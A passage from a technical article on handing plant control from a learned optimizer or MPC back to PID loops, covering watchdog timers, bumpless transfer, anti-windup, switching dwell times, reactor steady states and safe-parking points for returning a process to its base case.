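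Engineers can learn little about disturbances from quiet hours. They can instead use plant records to compare each valve's remaining range with the movement that the largest expected disturbance would require, without changing anything in the process.

A set-point step shows how the loop's dynamics have changed. In Skogestad and Grimholt's method, engineers turn off the integral term and choose a controller gain that makes the measurement overshoot by about 30%. They record the first peak, its time and the low point that follows, and can then end the test. In one example with a unit step, a controller gain of 1.5 gives a peak of 0.79 after 4.4 time units and a low point of 0.54. From these numbers, the method's formulas give a process gain of 0.994 (the true value is 1), a dead time of 1.67 and a time constant of 3.00. The controller stays on throughout, so the method also works for some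 unstable processes.

With these values, engineers can estimate the margin that the existing controller gain leaves at the new operating point:

$$GM \approx \frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\tau_1}{k\,K_c\,\theta}$$

For the tank at half flow, this gives 1.57. The integral term lowers the exact value to 1.4 because the base-case integral time is too short at that flow.

*Model-Free PID Tuning by Step-Response Inspection* (2026) tunes the loop without a model. The method makes one set-point step, inspects the response, adjusts the settings and repeats. One of the adjustments gradually pushes the loop towards instability, so a stability check limits it. *Sample-Efficient Counterfactual Tuning for Compressor Pressure Control* (2025) combines past plant records with very small tests near the current operating point, because a large test could take the compressor outside its safe operating range.

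Nobody can test every loop at every operating point. Desborough and Miller count 500 to 5,000 PID controllers in a typical plant and put the engineering cost of one model at $250 to $1,000, at prices from around the year 2000. At those prices, modelling 1,000 loops at one new point would cost between $250,000 and $1 million. It makes sense to test loops on unstable equipment first, then those whose valves the optimizer has moved close to a limit, and then those whose flow, dead time or composition has changed most.

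Automatic tools can monitor the remaining loops. Hägglund's *Industrial Applications of Automatic Performance Monitoring Tools* describes one procedure for detecting oscillating loops and another for sluggish ones. At a stable operating point, an oscillation that starts after the optimizer has moved the plant suggests that the process gain or dead time has risen, although a sticking valve can look the same. A loop that has become sluggish has probably lost process gain. Engineers can detect both problems while the optimizer is still running, if the PID loops are active beneath it.

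## The moment of transfer between controllers

A well-tuned PID loop with plenty of valve range can still upset the plant in its first few minutes of control if it starts from the wrong output or with the wrong set-point. For example, the optimizer's program might crash while the heated tank is running at half flow, without the reaction. Just before the crash, the optimizer is setting the heater power directly, at 63 kW, and the water is at 49.8°C. The idle PI loop beneath it has the base-case settings, a gain of 42 kW per degree and an integral time of 4 minutes.

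### Before anyone notices

For the first few seconds after the crash, the heater stays at 63 kW and the display shows a tank at steady state. The control system detects the crash with a watchdog, a timer that a working program keeps resetting. The program can reset it by sending a heartbeat, a signal that changes every few seconds, or by writing its next output on time.

An optimizer that writes every five minutes would trip a one-minute timer between writes. A troubleshooting table, ManualsOnline's *PID Function Block*, lists a timer set too low as one reason loops drop out of computer control. But a 20-minute timer can leave the plant on stale outputs for that long. A separate heartbeat avoids both problems because it can arrive every five seconds, however rarely the optimizer writes. Engineers should also check that the timer is on. In Emerson's DeltaV control system, the time-out has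 to be greater than zero for the timer to work, according to the forum thread *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*.

A heartbeat shows only that the program is running, so an optimizer stuck on one bad sensor reading can keep sending a normal heartbeat. Ai-OPs therefore recommends a selector that allows learned control only if the connection is valid and the model is in a good state.

Operators sometimes know well in advance that they will lose an optimizer. *Puesta en marcha de herramienta de control DMC en una planta*, by Cuadrado Alvarado, reprints AspenTech's list of settings for its MPC product DMCplus. One entry counts down the minutes after Composite, an optimizer that sits above the MPC, loses its software licence. The count starts at 14,400, so the crew has ten days to plan the step-down.

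### The mode each loop falls back to

When the timer runs out, each loop changes to a mode that engineers preconfigured. In the blocks that ManualsOnline describes, a loop that received set-points from the computer goes to automatic, and the PID keeps working. A loop that received valve positions goes to manual, and the valve stays where it is. The tank's heater would therefore stay at 63 kW unless engineers had added a selector that switches it to the PI loop.

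Yokogawa's *YVP110 User Manual* describes a common setting that sends a block to cascade mode when it loses its computer, if engineers have permitted that mode, and otherwise to automatic or manual. In cascade mode the block takes its set-point from another controller. If that controller has been idle since the optimizer took over, it may still have its base-case target, in which case the plant starts moving back toward the base case without anyone having decided that it should.

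Other equipment responds differently to a loss of communication. Beckhoff's *Behavior in the event of communication errors*, written for power plants, describes a choice between a configured default set-point and the last valid one. The controller also restores the last valid set-point after a restart. The System 32 manual on ManualsOnline describes an older controller that puts all its outputs in manual at zero if the host computer stops communicating. A zero output is dangerous for reactor cooling, though it is cautious for a heater.

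Fallback settings that are sensible individually can combine badly. If the tank's flow loop reverts to a default of 1 litre per second while the heater holds its last output of 63 kW, the water temperature approaches 35°C. An operator could make the same mistake by hand, but an automatic fallback repeats it at every failure.

A PID loop can also switch to manual as soon as it takes over if the plant is at an unusual operating point. According to Control, the PID blocks in many modern systems do this whenever a measurement leaves its configured range, even if the sensor is still accurate, unless someone has ticked the "use uncertain as good" box. For example, if engineers set a thermometer to read up to 60°C for the base case, the block would switch to manual when the optimizer had left the plant at 62°C.

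### Starting without a jump

Suppose that 30 seconds after the crash the watchdog expires and the selector gives the heater to the PI loop. The loop's output is a proportional part plus an integral part $I$, which here includes the constant $u_0$:

$$u = K_c\,e + I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{K_c}{\tau_I}\,e$$

With a set-point of 50°C the error is 0.2 degrees, so the proportional part is 8.4 kW. If the integral still holds the 126 kW of the base case, the heater jumps from 63 to 134 kW. To prevent this, the software works backwards from the heater's present power:

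$$I = u_{present} - K_c\,e = 63 - 8.4 = 54.6 \text{ kW}$$

This is bumpless transfer in its simplest form. The table compares four ways of starting the same loop.

| Set-point | Starting integral | Heater just after transfer | First change from the integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50°C | 126 kW | 134 kW | +2 kW per minute |
| 50°C | 54.6 kW | 63 kW | +2 kW per minute |
| 47°C | 180.6 kW | 63 kW | −29 kW per minute |
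| 49.8°C | 63 kW | 63 kW | None |

In the third row, someone has left the idle loop's setpoint at 47°C. The transfer is bumpless, so an operator watching the heater at that moment would see nothing wrong. But the loop immediately starts cooling the water to 47°C, and its high gain makes the cooling fast.

The fourth row sets the set-point to the present measurement. In the discussion *What is the definition of PID bumpless transfer*, Brian Hrankowsky reports that nearly everyone at his plants takes "bumpless transfer" to include this step when a loop goes from manual to automatic. The step prevents the drift, but it also makes the target whatever the measurement happens to be at that moment. If a passing disturbance has cooled the tank to 46°C when the optimizer fails, the loop will hold 46°C.

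The optimizer's last set-point, if there is one, is usually a better target than the present measurement, but it can also be wrong. If the optimizer fails while it is writing the temporary 56°C set-point from the earlier example, neither that set-point nor the measurement of about 46°C matches the real target of 50°C. Engineers could solve this by having the optimizer write its intended steady target to the control system as a separate number. This number is even more important for an optimizer that moves valves directly, because it leaves no set-point behind.

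### When the last output was temporary

The tank can drift after a transfer even when the set-point is right. If the optimizer fails while it is briefly heating at 80 kW, bumpless transfer starts the PI loop at 80 kW, although the tank needs only 63 kW to stay at 50°C. The loop can remove the extra 17 kW only by letting the tank run too warm for a while. With the loop's present gain, this takes 1.6 degree-minutes above the set-point, such as 0.4 degrees for four minutes. With a gain of 5.3 kW per degree, the lowest that the earlier disturbance calculation allowed, it takes 13 degree-minutes.

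A jump would be better here. *On Controller Initialization in multivariable Switching* does not assume that a bumpless transfer gives the smallest upset. Its method chooses the new controller's starting state to minimise a combined cost of the later errors and control moves, and this suppresses most of the transient. Paxman and Vinnicombe, in *Stability of Reset Switching Systems*, give the solution for a linear plant with state $x_G$ and a controller with state $x_K$:

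$$x_K = -P_{22}^{-1}P_{21}\,x_G$$

The matrix $P$ comes from a combined model of the plant and controller, and the formula gives the controller state that minimizes the remaining deviation. If the tank is steady at its target temperature, the heater goes straight to 63 kW. But the calculation needs an accurate model and the full plant state at an operating point where engineers may have neither. Bumpless transfer needs only the present output, the measurement and the set-point, which is a good reason to use it in most plants.

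### Integral windup

The integral term can build up a large excess long before a transfer. At a flow of 1.15 litres per second and with incoming water at 15°C, the tank's heater runs at its maximum of 150 kW and the water stays near 46°C. The error of almost 4 degrees makes the integral grow by 41 kW every minute, although the heater cannot supply any of it. After an hour, the integral is about 2,500 kW too high. When the incoming water returns to 20°C, the heater stays at full power until the integral has shed the excess. This takes nearly four hours because the tank gets only about 1 degree above its target, even at full power.

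Integral windup happens when a valve reaches its limit and breaks the feedback loop that normally keeps the controller's integrator stable. 20-sim's *Anti-Windup*, a help page for simulation software, explains that an integrator is unstable by itself.

An idle PID loop has no effect on the valve, so it can wind up even while the optimizer is working properly. If the tank's PI loop keeps calculating with a set-point of 50°C while the optimizer holds the tank at 50.5°C, the loop's output falls from 63 kW to zero in 12 minutes. The heater then switches off at the moment of transfer, even if the optimizer doesn't fail until months later.

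Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a simple cure for saturation, which is to freeze the integral while the output is at its limit. For an idle loop this is not enough, since it would freeze the output at zero. Output tracking deals with both cases by adding a second term to the integral:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{K_c}{\tau_I}\,e + \frac{u_{actual} - u}{T_t}$$

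Here $u$ is the output the loop calculates, $u_{actual}$ is the output that reaches the plant, and the tracking time $T_t$ determines how quickly the loop closes the gap between them. The textbook chapter *Implementation* includes this correction in its code for a PID controller. Sala (2023), in *Controladores PID con “tracking mode”*, uses the same correction for windup, for changes between manual and automatic, and for controllers that become active during recovery from a fault.

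Tracking can still leave a small jump at transfer. While the optimizer holds 50.5°C, the error pulls the idle loop's output down and the tracking term pushes it back up. With a tracking time of one minute, the output settles 5 kW below the heater's actual power. A tracking time of six seconds reduces the difference to 0.5 kW, and recalculating $I$ at the moment of transfer removes it.

The optimizer needs similar information when it takes back control. Ai-OPs usually includes the final output among the optimizer's measurements so that it can start from the fallback's last position. Whether it takes over smoothly depends on its training.

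### What an MPC has to load

An MPC that sits above PID loops first has to read the set-points those loops are using. Rockwell Automation's *Modular Multivariable Control (MMC)* describes one method, in which the multivariable controller sets its own output to a supplied value while a lower loop requests initialization. When control passes down from the optimizer, the controllers are therefore initialized from the bottom up. The PID loop takes the valve's position, and the MPC then takes the PID loop's set-point.

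The MPC also needs a record of recent control moves, because its predictions add up their delayed effects. Suppose the optimizer raised the half-flow tank's heater power by 5 kW and failed 20 minutes later. By then the water has warmed by about 1.5 degrees, and it will warm by another 0.9. An MPC with an empty record predicts no further change. If its target is the temperature the tank is already approaching, it adds nearly 2 kW of unneeded heat, even if its model is exactly right.

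An MPC corrects its predictions by adding a disturbance estimate. A newly started MPC can set its predictions equal to the present measurements, but it has no history from which to judge whether the model fits. According to the settings that Cuadrado Alvarado reprints, initialising the predictions in DMCplus also restarts the running total of prediction errors, so engineers lose that total when they want to know how badly the model has been predicting at the optimizer's operating point.

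Limits need a decision. DMCplus has a setting for what happens when Composite stops while a measurement is outside the MPC's own operating limits. If the tank is at 54°C and its upper limit is 52°C, the engineer has three options:

- With 0, the limits stay as they are and the MPC cools the tank to 52°C.
- With 1, the upper limit moves to 54°C, and the MPC may leave the tank there or cool it if that is cheaper.
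- With 2, both limits move to 54°C, which becomes a set-point.

If 54°C is also beyond a wider engineering limit, the software uses that limit instead. The setting, which is 0 by default, largely determines whether the MPC holds the tank's temperature or starts to bring it back. It applies only to measurements. For an input such as the tank's flow, which was below the MPC's minimum in an earlier example, engineers have to add an artificial measurement that copies the input.

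The MPC also needs a signal showing which PID loops have a valve at its limit. DMCplus reads a code for each loop that can block moves up, moves down or both. The default permits both, and AspenTech advises warning the operators if no better information is available. The code is especially important when an optimizer has left a steam valve nearly closed.

Most of these problems disappear if the MPC runs in the background all the time. It receives the moves that the optimizer actually makes, updates its disturbance estimate, and can act at its next cycle. Paxman and Vinnicombe describe a stricter version of this idea for linear controllers, in which every controller's internal state evolves in the same way whichever controller is active. With the right structure, the plant then stays stable for any sequence of switches. Even so, deviations in their example took more than 50 seconds to die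 away. Resetting the controllers' states at each switch made this much faster.

A background MPC still needs its own computer, and suitable limits and targets for the optimizer's point.

### All layers at once or one at a time

Every transfer disturbs the plant a little, and a second transfer that comes too soon can add to the first disturbance. *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) describes a method for controlling an unsteady flow that separates the two transfers. A complex controller starts from zero and runs until its starting transient has died away. The method then initialises a simpler controller from the recent signals and switches to it seamlessly. This favours letting a healthy MPC settle the plant before passing control to the PID loops.

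Going straight to PID makes more sense when the MPC is affected by the same fault as the optimizer, such as a bad thermometer, or when the MPC's limits exclude the present operating point. Switching to the MPC first would then only add another disturbance.

Switching off only some of the optimizer's outputs changes the plant that the optimizer controls. If the PI loop takes over the tank's heater while the optimizer keeps control of the flow, the optimizer is working alongside a heater loop that was not part of its training. It may raise the flow and rely on extra heat that now arrives differently. Engineers should test such partial step-downs in simulation. If they have not, switching off all the outputs that act on the same equipment at the same time is safer.

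The wait at each layer depends on how quickly the plant settles. The half-flow tank takes 80 minutes to settle with a fixed heater, and a good control loop shortens this. A practical rule would require both a minimum time and evidence that the plant has settled, such as measurements inside their usual band and valves that are no longer moving steadily in one direction.

A second failure can force the next transfer early, and the detection times then add up. If the optimizer's watchdog takes 10 minutes and the MPC's takes 3, an MPC that fails as soon as it takes over leaves the plant without new output from either layer for up to 13 minutes. If working PID loops sit beneath them, the main effect is stale set-points. If both layers moved the valves directly, the valves would be frozen for those 13 minutes. In the half-flow tank with the reaction, a deviation would grow by about a third in that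 time. In the textbook reactor described earlier, where deviations double every 15 seconds, the temperature would reach a limit long before the MPC's watchdog tripped.

### Two good controllers that fail together

A plant can become unstable even if every controller would stabilise it alone. Paxman and Vinnicombe give an example with a lightly damped plant, which behaves like a weight on a spring with little friction:

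$$\ddot y + 0.2\,\dot y + y = u, \qquad u = -k\,y$$

The controller acts as a second spring. A gain of $k=2$ makes the total stiffness 3, and $k=4$ makes it 5. With either gain, the swings shrink by half about every 7 seconds.

If a supervisor switches to the stiffer controller whenever the weight is furthest from the centre, and to the softer one whenever it is moving fastest, the weight gains energy on every swing because it moves outwards against the soft spring and comes back under the stiff one. According to the equations, each swing is about 10% larger than the one before, and the motion grows without limit.

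The cure is to switch less often. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, review the general result that sufficiently slow switching between stable linear systems keeps the whole system stable. The shortest safe stay with one controller is the dwell time. In the spring example, two successive switches can enlarge the motion by a factor of at most 1.29, while friction shrinks it by $e^{-0.1t}$. The motion must therefore die out if

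$$1.29\,e^{-0.1(t_1+t_2)} < 1$$

where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the times spent with each controller. They have to add up to more than about 2.6 seconds, so a minimum stay of 1.3 seconds is enough. The harmful pattern switches every 0.8 seconds on average.

Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, use a dwell time to make learning safe. Their program chooses among several controllers, favouring those that would have cost least so far. To compare them fairly, it works out the effect of each past disturbance and simulates how every controller would have responded. A filter then blocks any switch until the present controller has run for at least $\tau$ steps, with

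$$\tau > \frac{\log\kappa}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the largest factor by which a deviation can initially grow under any of the controllers, and $\rho$ is the factor by which it then shrinks at each step. If a deviation can triple before it shrinks by 10% a minute, the formula gives a minimum wait of 11 minutes. Waiting longer is worthwhile because it lowers the guaranteed limit on the effect of continuing disturbances, from about 52 times the limit for a single controller's steady response at 11 minutes to less than 6 times at 20 minutes.

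The guarantee requires a known plant model and controllers that are all stabilising. A switch between two tested PID tunings could meet these conditions, but a switch to or from a learned optimizer at a new operating point may not. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) covers linear controllers on a plant whose dynamics are initially unknown. In that setting, the minimum wait before a switch depends on both the outgoing and incoming controllers, so the wait before going from PID to MPC may differ from the wait before going from MPC to PID.

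*Gain-Scheduling Data-Enabled Predictive Control for Nonlinear Systems with Linearized Operating Regions* (2025) notes that a dwell time can delay a switch the plant needs. If the optimizer has crashed or the temperature is near a limit, the plant cannot wait 11 minutes. It therefore makes sense to step down without the wait and apply it only when stepping back up. HMS Networks' *Industrial Automation Tech Note 35* describes an input/output module with this asymmetry. The module enters fail-safe mode automatically after a missed heartbeat, but the computer regains control only after an operator resets the module.

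Hysteresis also limits switching, by using different thresholds for leaving a controller and returning to it. If the thresholds are a distance $h$ apart and the measured quantity can change by at most $v$ per minute, at least $h/v$ minutes must pass between switches. With thresholds of 50°C and 54°C and a temperature that can change by at most 0.5°C per minute, the shortest interval is eight minutes. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves a bound of this kind and uses it to guarantee stability. Noise can shorten this interval if the software compares raw readings with the thresholds, since a faulty thermometer's reading can jump four degrees at once.

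Switching between two learned controllers can take a lot of tuning. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) describes laboratory work in which one policy swings up a pendulum on a moving cart and another balances it. The researchers first allowed the switch only within a calculated region from which the balancing policy could succeed, but this was too restrictive. They got satisfactory handovers by widening the bounds and making the rule for leaving balancing slower than the rule for entering it, without a fixed dwell time. In one run, the pendulum swung for 200 seconds without entering the region where the switch was allowed.

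*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* allows switching between controllers at every step. Switching this often could wear a real valve and cause repeated small jumps, so engineers would need to add output tracking and probably a minimum time on each controller, then check that the method's guarantee still applies.

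## Moving the plant back to its base case

Once a working controller has taken over smoothly, the crew can start moving the plant. A planned return needs a known starting point, a target, a route, a speed and a controller that works along the whole route. The target is usually the base case, but a nearer waiting point may be easier to reach, and sometimes a shutdown is safer.

Choosing what controls the plant during the return is the hardest part. If the crew switched the optimizer off because its decisions looked wrong, it should not control the return either. But the MPC model and the PID settings may fit only conditions near the base case, and the plant isn't there yet. Some controller or person still has to bring it close.

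The heated reaction tank is unstable at half flow but becomes stable once the flow passes 0.71 litres per second. An operator who raises the flow by 0.01 litres per second each minute, with the heater following a planned schedule, reaches that point in 21 minutes. A small uncorrected temperature deviation grows by only about a quarter in that time, so a person could control the tank manually until it is stable.

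A reactor whose deviations double every 15 seconds needs automatic feedback from the start. The temperature loop already holding the reactor can often supply it, provided its set-point moves gradually. Engineers can also have the optimizer calculate a return route while it is working properly and store it in the DCS. The stored route helps if the network link is lost, but not if the optimizer's decisions are the problem.

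Replaying the optimizer's recorded moves in reverse may not return the plant to its base case, even though the plant has already been at every point on that path. The feed or the weather may have changed since then. Even if nothing has changed, some plants have several steady states at the same valve positions, so the plant may settle at a different one.

### Three temperatures at the same settings

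At a steady state, a heat-releasing reaction in a stirred reactor produces heat as fast as the outflow and the cooling remove it. Heat removal rises in a straight line with temperature, while heat production follows an S-shaped curve. Production is small in a cold reactor, climbs steeply as the reaction speeds up, and levels off when little reactant is left. The line can cross the curve three times, so the reactor can have steady states at three different temperatures.

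Uppal, Ray and Poore worked out the theory for stirred reactors in 1974. In *The dynamic behavior of a CSTR* (1979), Schmitz, Bautz and colleagues applied its methods to a real reaction, between sodium thiosulfate and hydrogen peroxide, and combined them with experiments.

A simulated reactor in Gandhi (2010), *A safe-parking framework to handle faults in nonlinear process systems*, provides numbers for an example. Raw material A turns into product B in 100 litres of liquid, which stay in the reactor for one minute on average. The normal operating point is 393 K, with a heat supply $Q$ of 10 kJ per second. If we express heat as the number of degrees by which it would warm the liquid, Gandhi's parameters give this balance:

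$$146\,\frac{k}{1+k} = T - 310 - 2.5\,Q, \qquad k = 7.2\times 10^{10}\,e^{-10\,000/T}$$

The left side is the heat generated and the right side is the net heat removed. When $Q = 10$, the two sides are equal at about 336 K, 393 K and 479 K. Less than 1% of A reacts at the lowest temperature, 39% at the middle one and 98% at the highest. The cold and hot states are stable, but the middle state is unstable, and a deviation from it doubles about every 20 seconds.

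Suppose an optimizer rewarded for making B has taken the reactor to 479 K. Restoring the base-case feed and heat supply changes nothing, because the reactor already has those settings in the hot state. If the operator instead removes heat at a steady 2 kJ per second, the reaction dies out and the reactor cools to about 305 K. Restoring the heat supply to 10 then warms it only to 336 K. No fixed settings will bring this reactor to 393 K and keep it there, so a fast controller has to take over as the reactor cools and hold it at that temperature.

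Engineers call the sudden jumps ignition and extinction. *Section 7* of a Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute teaching module on stirred reactors describes both in a reactor whose cooling jacket slowly changes temperature. As the jacket warms, the reactor's temperature rises gradually, then jumps to a high value. If the jacket then cools, the reactor stays hot until the jacket is well below the temperature at which ignition occurred, and then the reactor's temperature suddenly drops. In Gandhi's reactor, ignition occurs when the heat supply rises above about 17 kJ per second, and the temperature climbs from 368 K to almost 500 K. Extinction occurs only when the operator stops heating and removes about 1.7 kJ per second.

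A temperature controller can hold the reactor at points between the stable states. The balance gives the heat supply that it would need at each one:

| Temperature | Heat supply needed to stay there |
|---|---|
| 479 K | 10 kJ/s |
| 450 K | 1 kJ/s |
| 430 K | −1.7 kJ/s (cooling) |
| 410 K | 2 kJ/s |
| 393 K | 10 kJ/s |

On a slow return, the controller first cuts the heat and then cools. Below 430 K it has to heat again, although the target is still lower, because each degree of cooling reduces the heat the reaction produces by more than it reduces the heat removed. An operator who didn't expect this might think the controller had failed.

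The final effect of extra heat on reactor temperature has opposite signs above and below 430 K, so a single linear MPC model cannot cover the whole route. A fast temperature loop has a better chance of working, since extra heat always warms the reactor at first. Engineers would still have to check that the loop is strong enough for the unstable part of the route.

### How fast to go

A set-point that moves at a steady rate is called a ramp. Suppose that another reactor is 22 K hotter than its base case and its temperature loop responds with a time constant $\tau$ of 10 minutes. At a rate $r$ of 0.5 K per minute, the ramp takes 44 minutes. If the loop behaves in the simplest way, the reactor's lag behind the set-point is

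$$r\,\tau\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

which approaches 5 K. The reactor is therefore still about 5 K too hot when the ramp ends, and it takes another 23 minutes to come within half a degree of its target. The whole move takes 67 minutes. At half the rate the lag is only 2.5 K, but the ramp alone takes 88 minutes.

The lag matters when several variables have to move together. If a program lowers the feed rate according to the temperature set-point, the feed rate will be about 10 minutes ahead of the reactor for most of the move. The feed rate should follow the measured temperature instead. The program should also pause the ramp if the lag grows well beyond 5 K, since that means the loop has run out of cooling or responds more slowly than expected.

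Thick metal limits the rate, because the side of a wall in contact with the liquid changes temperature first. During a long ramp, the difference across a wall of thickness $L$ with an insulated outer side is

$$\Delta T_{wall} = \frac{r\,L^2}{2\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ describes how quickly heat spreads through the metal, about 4 mm² per second for stainless steel. A 50 mm wall has a difference of 2.6 K at 0.5 K per minute and 26 K at 5 K per minute. The faster ramp puts ten times as much thermal stress on the wall, and a wall twice as thick would have four times the difference.

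Pressure can limit the return to the base case whether the plant has to warm up or cool down. In a closed vessel containing only water and steam at 100°C, warming by 22 K roughly doubles the pressure to 2.1 bar, while cooling by 22 K lowers it to 0.44 bar, which could collapse a vessel not built for a vacuum.

A slow ramp also produces more off-specification material. If the plant makes 10 tonnes an hour and none of it is saleable during the 67-minute move, the crew has to store or rework about 11 tonnes. If the downstream tank is full, the crew may have to return faster or pause at an intermediate point where the product is still good.

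### Choosing a place to wait

The safe-park points that Gandhi and Mhaskar proposed for failed valves and other actuators give the crew a target other than the base case.

The waiting point $x_c$ has to be a steady state that the plant can reach with the inputs that still work. If the first input is stuck at $u_{1,failed}$, this means

$$f(x_c) + g_1(x_c)\,u_{1,failed} + \sum_{i=2}^{m} g_i(x_c)\,u_i = 0$$

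for some values of the other inputs within their limits. Here $f$ describes how the plant changes by itself, and each $g_i$ describes the effect of one input.

The method then uses two stability regions. $\Omega_c$ contains the states from which the reduced set of inputs can bring the plant to the waiting point, and $\Omega_n$ contains those from which the full set can bring it to the normal point. At the moment of the fault, the plant has to satisfy

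$$x(t_{fault}) \in \Omega_c, \qquad x_c \in \Omega_n$$

In other words, the plant can reach the waiting point and return from it to normal operation. The main theorem also requires all of $\Omega_c$ to lie inside $\Omega_n$, so that normal control can resume whenever the repair is finished. Without this stricter condition, the crew may have to keep the reduced controller running after the repair until the plant enters $\Omega_n$.

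Engineers can calculate the candidate points and their regions in advance for every valve with a known fail-safe position. When a fault occurs, the software only has to check which regions contain the plant's current state. Gandhi and Mhaskar use a nonlinear MPC, but any controller with a calculated stability region would work.

### The reactor with a failed heating valve

They tested the method on the reactor with the normal point at 393 K. In the simulation, the heating valve fails shut after 0.16 minutes, while the reactor is still heading to that point. The normal point needs 10 kJ per second of heating, so no setting of the feed and cooling can hold the reactor there. The balance above shows that if the crew kept the usual feed without heating, a reactor at the normal point would go out and cool to about 310 K.

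Each waiting point in the example keeps the reactor warm with a richer feed, so that the reaction supplies the missing heat:

| Point | Concentration of A | Temperature | Result after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.447 kmol/m³ | 393 K | |
| S1 | 1.05 kmol/m³ | 396 K | Cannot return |
| S2 | 0.93 kmol/m³ | 393 K | Returns |
| S3 | 0.81 kmol/m³ | 391 K | Returns |

The simulated repair comes at eight minutes. From S1 the reactor cannot resume normal operation even with every valve working, because S1 is outside $\Omega_n$. S1 and S2 differ by only 3 K and 0.12 kmol/m³. An operator looking only at the temperature would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

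When several points pass the test, the method compares their costs:

$$J = J_{tr} + J_s + J_r$$

The cost terms cover the move to the waiting point, the stay there and the return. A quick simulation at the time of the fault estimated a cost of 2,406 for S2 and 1,209 for S3. The full simulation gave 4,072 and 1,105, so the estimate for S2 was far too low but the ranking was right. S3 probably costs less because it needs about 4 kJ per second of cooling, compared with about 14 for S2. These cooling figures come from the heat balance, and the paper appears to have swapped the settings for the two points.

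The choice of waiting point also depends on how long the repair is expected to take. Gandhi and Mhaskar suggest giving more weight to the cost of staying at the waiting point if the repair will be long, and to the cost of returning from it if the repair will be short. A crew waiting an hour for an optimizer to restart could accept an expensive waiting point that is close to the optimizer's operating point. If the optimizer will be out of service for a month, the base case is probably better.

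Gandhi's thesis also tests the method when the controller has to estimate some states because it cannot measure them. In one simulation, the controller chose a waiting point before its estimates had settled, and the plant could not reach it. The controller then waited for the estimates to settle and chose another point. The plant reached that point and later returned to normal operation.

A model of a styrene polymerization reactor had a fault in one of the monomer streams, which carry the raw material. When the controller kept trying to hold the normal operating point, the reactor settled at a different steady state. Aiming at a target that the remaining equipment can't reach is dangerous because the working valves may go to their limits and move the plant to a state nobody chose.

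### A second reactor downstream

A good waiting point for one unit can be bad for the next. In *A Safe-parking framework for plant-wide fault-tolerant control*, Gandhi and Mhaskar simulate two reactors in series. They also require the first reactor's waiting point to be in the set $D$, the conditions under which the second reactor can stay at its normal point using its own inputs.

The first reactor normally runs at 424 K with 1.69 kmol/m³ of A, but it can't do so with a failed heating coil. One candidate operating point, at 453 K and 2.58 kmol/m³, was safe for the first reactor but upset the second. Another, at 472 K and 1.90 kmol/m³, let the second reactor stay at its normal point. This better candidate was 47 K hotter than normal, compared with 28 K for the other, but its concentration of A was much closer to normal, which probably mattered more to the second reactor.

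After a different fault, the feed to the first reactor could not go below 6 kmol/m³. No waiting point satisfied both reactors, so the method parked them together, the first at 445 K and the second at 437 K. Both returned to normal after the simulated repair.

When a learned optimizer runs several units, returning one to its base case can upset another that was running well. The crew needs either a point where the first unit can wait without upsetting the others or a plan to move the units together.

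### When the optimizer fails and the valves still work

After an optimizer failure, all the valves usually still work, but a simpler controller moves them. Engineers can adapt the method by calculating $\Omega_c$ for the fallback controller, using its real tuning and valve range, and $\Omega_n$ for the controller that will take the plant the rest of the way to the base case.

Moving the set-point in stages also avoids the problem of the first stretch, because no single controller has to be reliable over the whole route. Suppose tests at several set-points have confirmed that a PI loop can recover the reactor from anywhere within 8 K of its set-point, and the reactor is 22 K above the base case. The crew can move the set-point to 14 K above the base case, wait for the reactor to settle, then move it to 6 K and finally to zero. Each starting temperature is within 8 K of the next set-point.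 Engineers would have to test the loop at three set-points, which is much less work than verifying one controller for the whole range.

The plant's state keeps changing while the crew diagnoses a fault. In *Integrated Fault Diagnosis and Robust Safe-Parking for Fault-Tolerant Control of Nonlinear Systems*, Du, Nease and Mhaskar simulate a cooling valve that sticks at an unknown position. Their program needed four alarms in a row to confirm the fault, and it switched off the heating after the first to make the diagnosis clearer. Confirmation took 7.5 minutes, during which the reactor cooled from 396 K to 358 K. The program estimated a range for the valve's position, chose a temporary operating point at 375 K that was valid for the whole range, and later returned the reactor to 405 K.

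The waiting point therefore has to be reachable from the state the plant will be in after the diagnosis. If a crew needs ten minutes to find out why an optimizer has failed, it should plan from the state it expects the plant to be in by then, or first hold the plant with a simple control loop.

### Runbacks, grade changes and automated procedures

When a large power station unit loses a feedwater pump or a fan, a program called a runback automatically and quickly lowers the unit's output to a level that the remaining equipment can support. Engineers choose the target and the rate for each failure beforehand. They can test a runback by stopping a pump while the unit is at high load.

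A runback can fail because it is too slow if the plant runs out of something, such as water, before it finishes. Suppose a boiler loses one of its two pumps at full load, and the other can supply 60% of the full-load flow. Between its normal level and its low-level trip, the boiler holds as much water as it uses in 30 seconds at full load. If the output falls steadily to 60% over $t$ seconds, the shortfall averages 20% of the full-load flow, so the boiler avoids a trip only if $0.2\,t < 30$, which means the runback must take less than 150 seconds. At an ordinary rate of 3% per minute, the boiler would trip after about 80 seconds.

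Polymer plants regularly move between operating points to make different grades of plastic. Gandhi writes that demand for high-quality polymers has encouraged controllers that reduce off-specification product during these changes. In a well-mixed reactor where material stays for two hours on average, 5% of the old grade remains six hours after a perfect change of conditions. Engineers can shorten the transition by overshooting. If a property has to rise from 10 to 20, they can make polymer with a value of 25 until the reactor average reaches 20, which takes about 2.2 hours, and then return to the normal recipe.

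Operators know the start and end points of a grade change and have usually made it before, but an optimizer's operating point may be new, in which case nobody has practised returning from it to the base case. Researchers have studied similar mode changes on the Tennessee Eastman simulated plant. A company could give its operators some practice by scheduling returns to the base case from the optimizer's usual operating points while the optimizer is still available to help.

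A reference governor is a small program that sits above an existing loop and limits how far its set-point may move. At each step it calculates

$$v_k = v_{k-1} + \kappa\,(r - v_{k-1}), \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1$$

where $r$ is the final target and $v$ is the set-point that the loop receives. It chooses the largest $\kappa$ for which a model predicts that the plant will stay within its limits.

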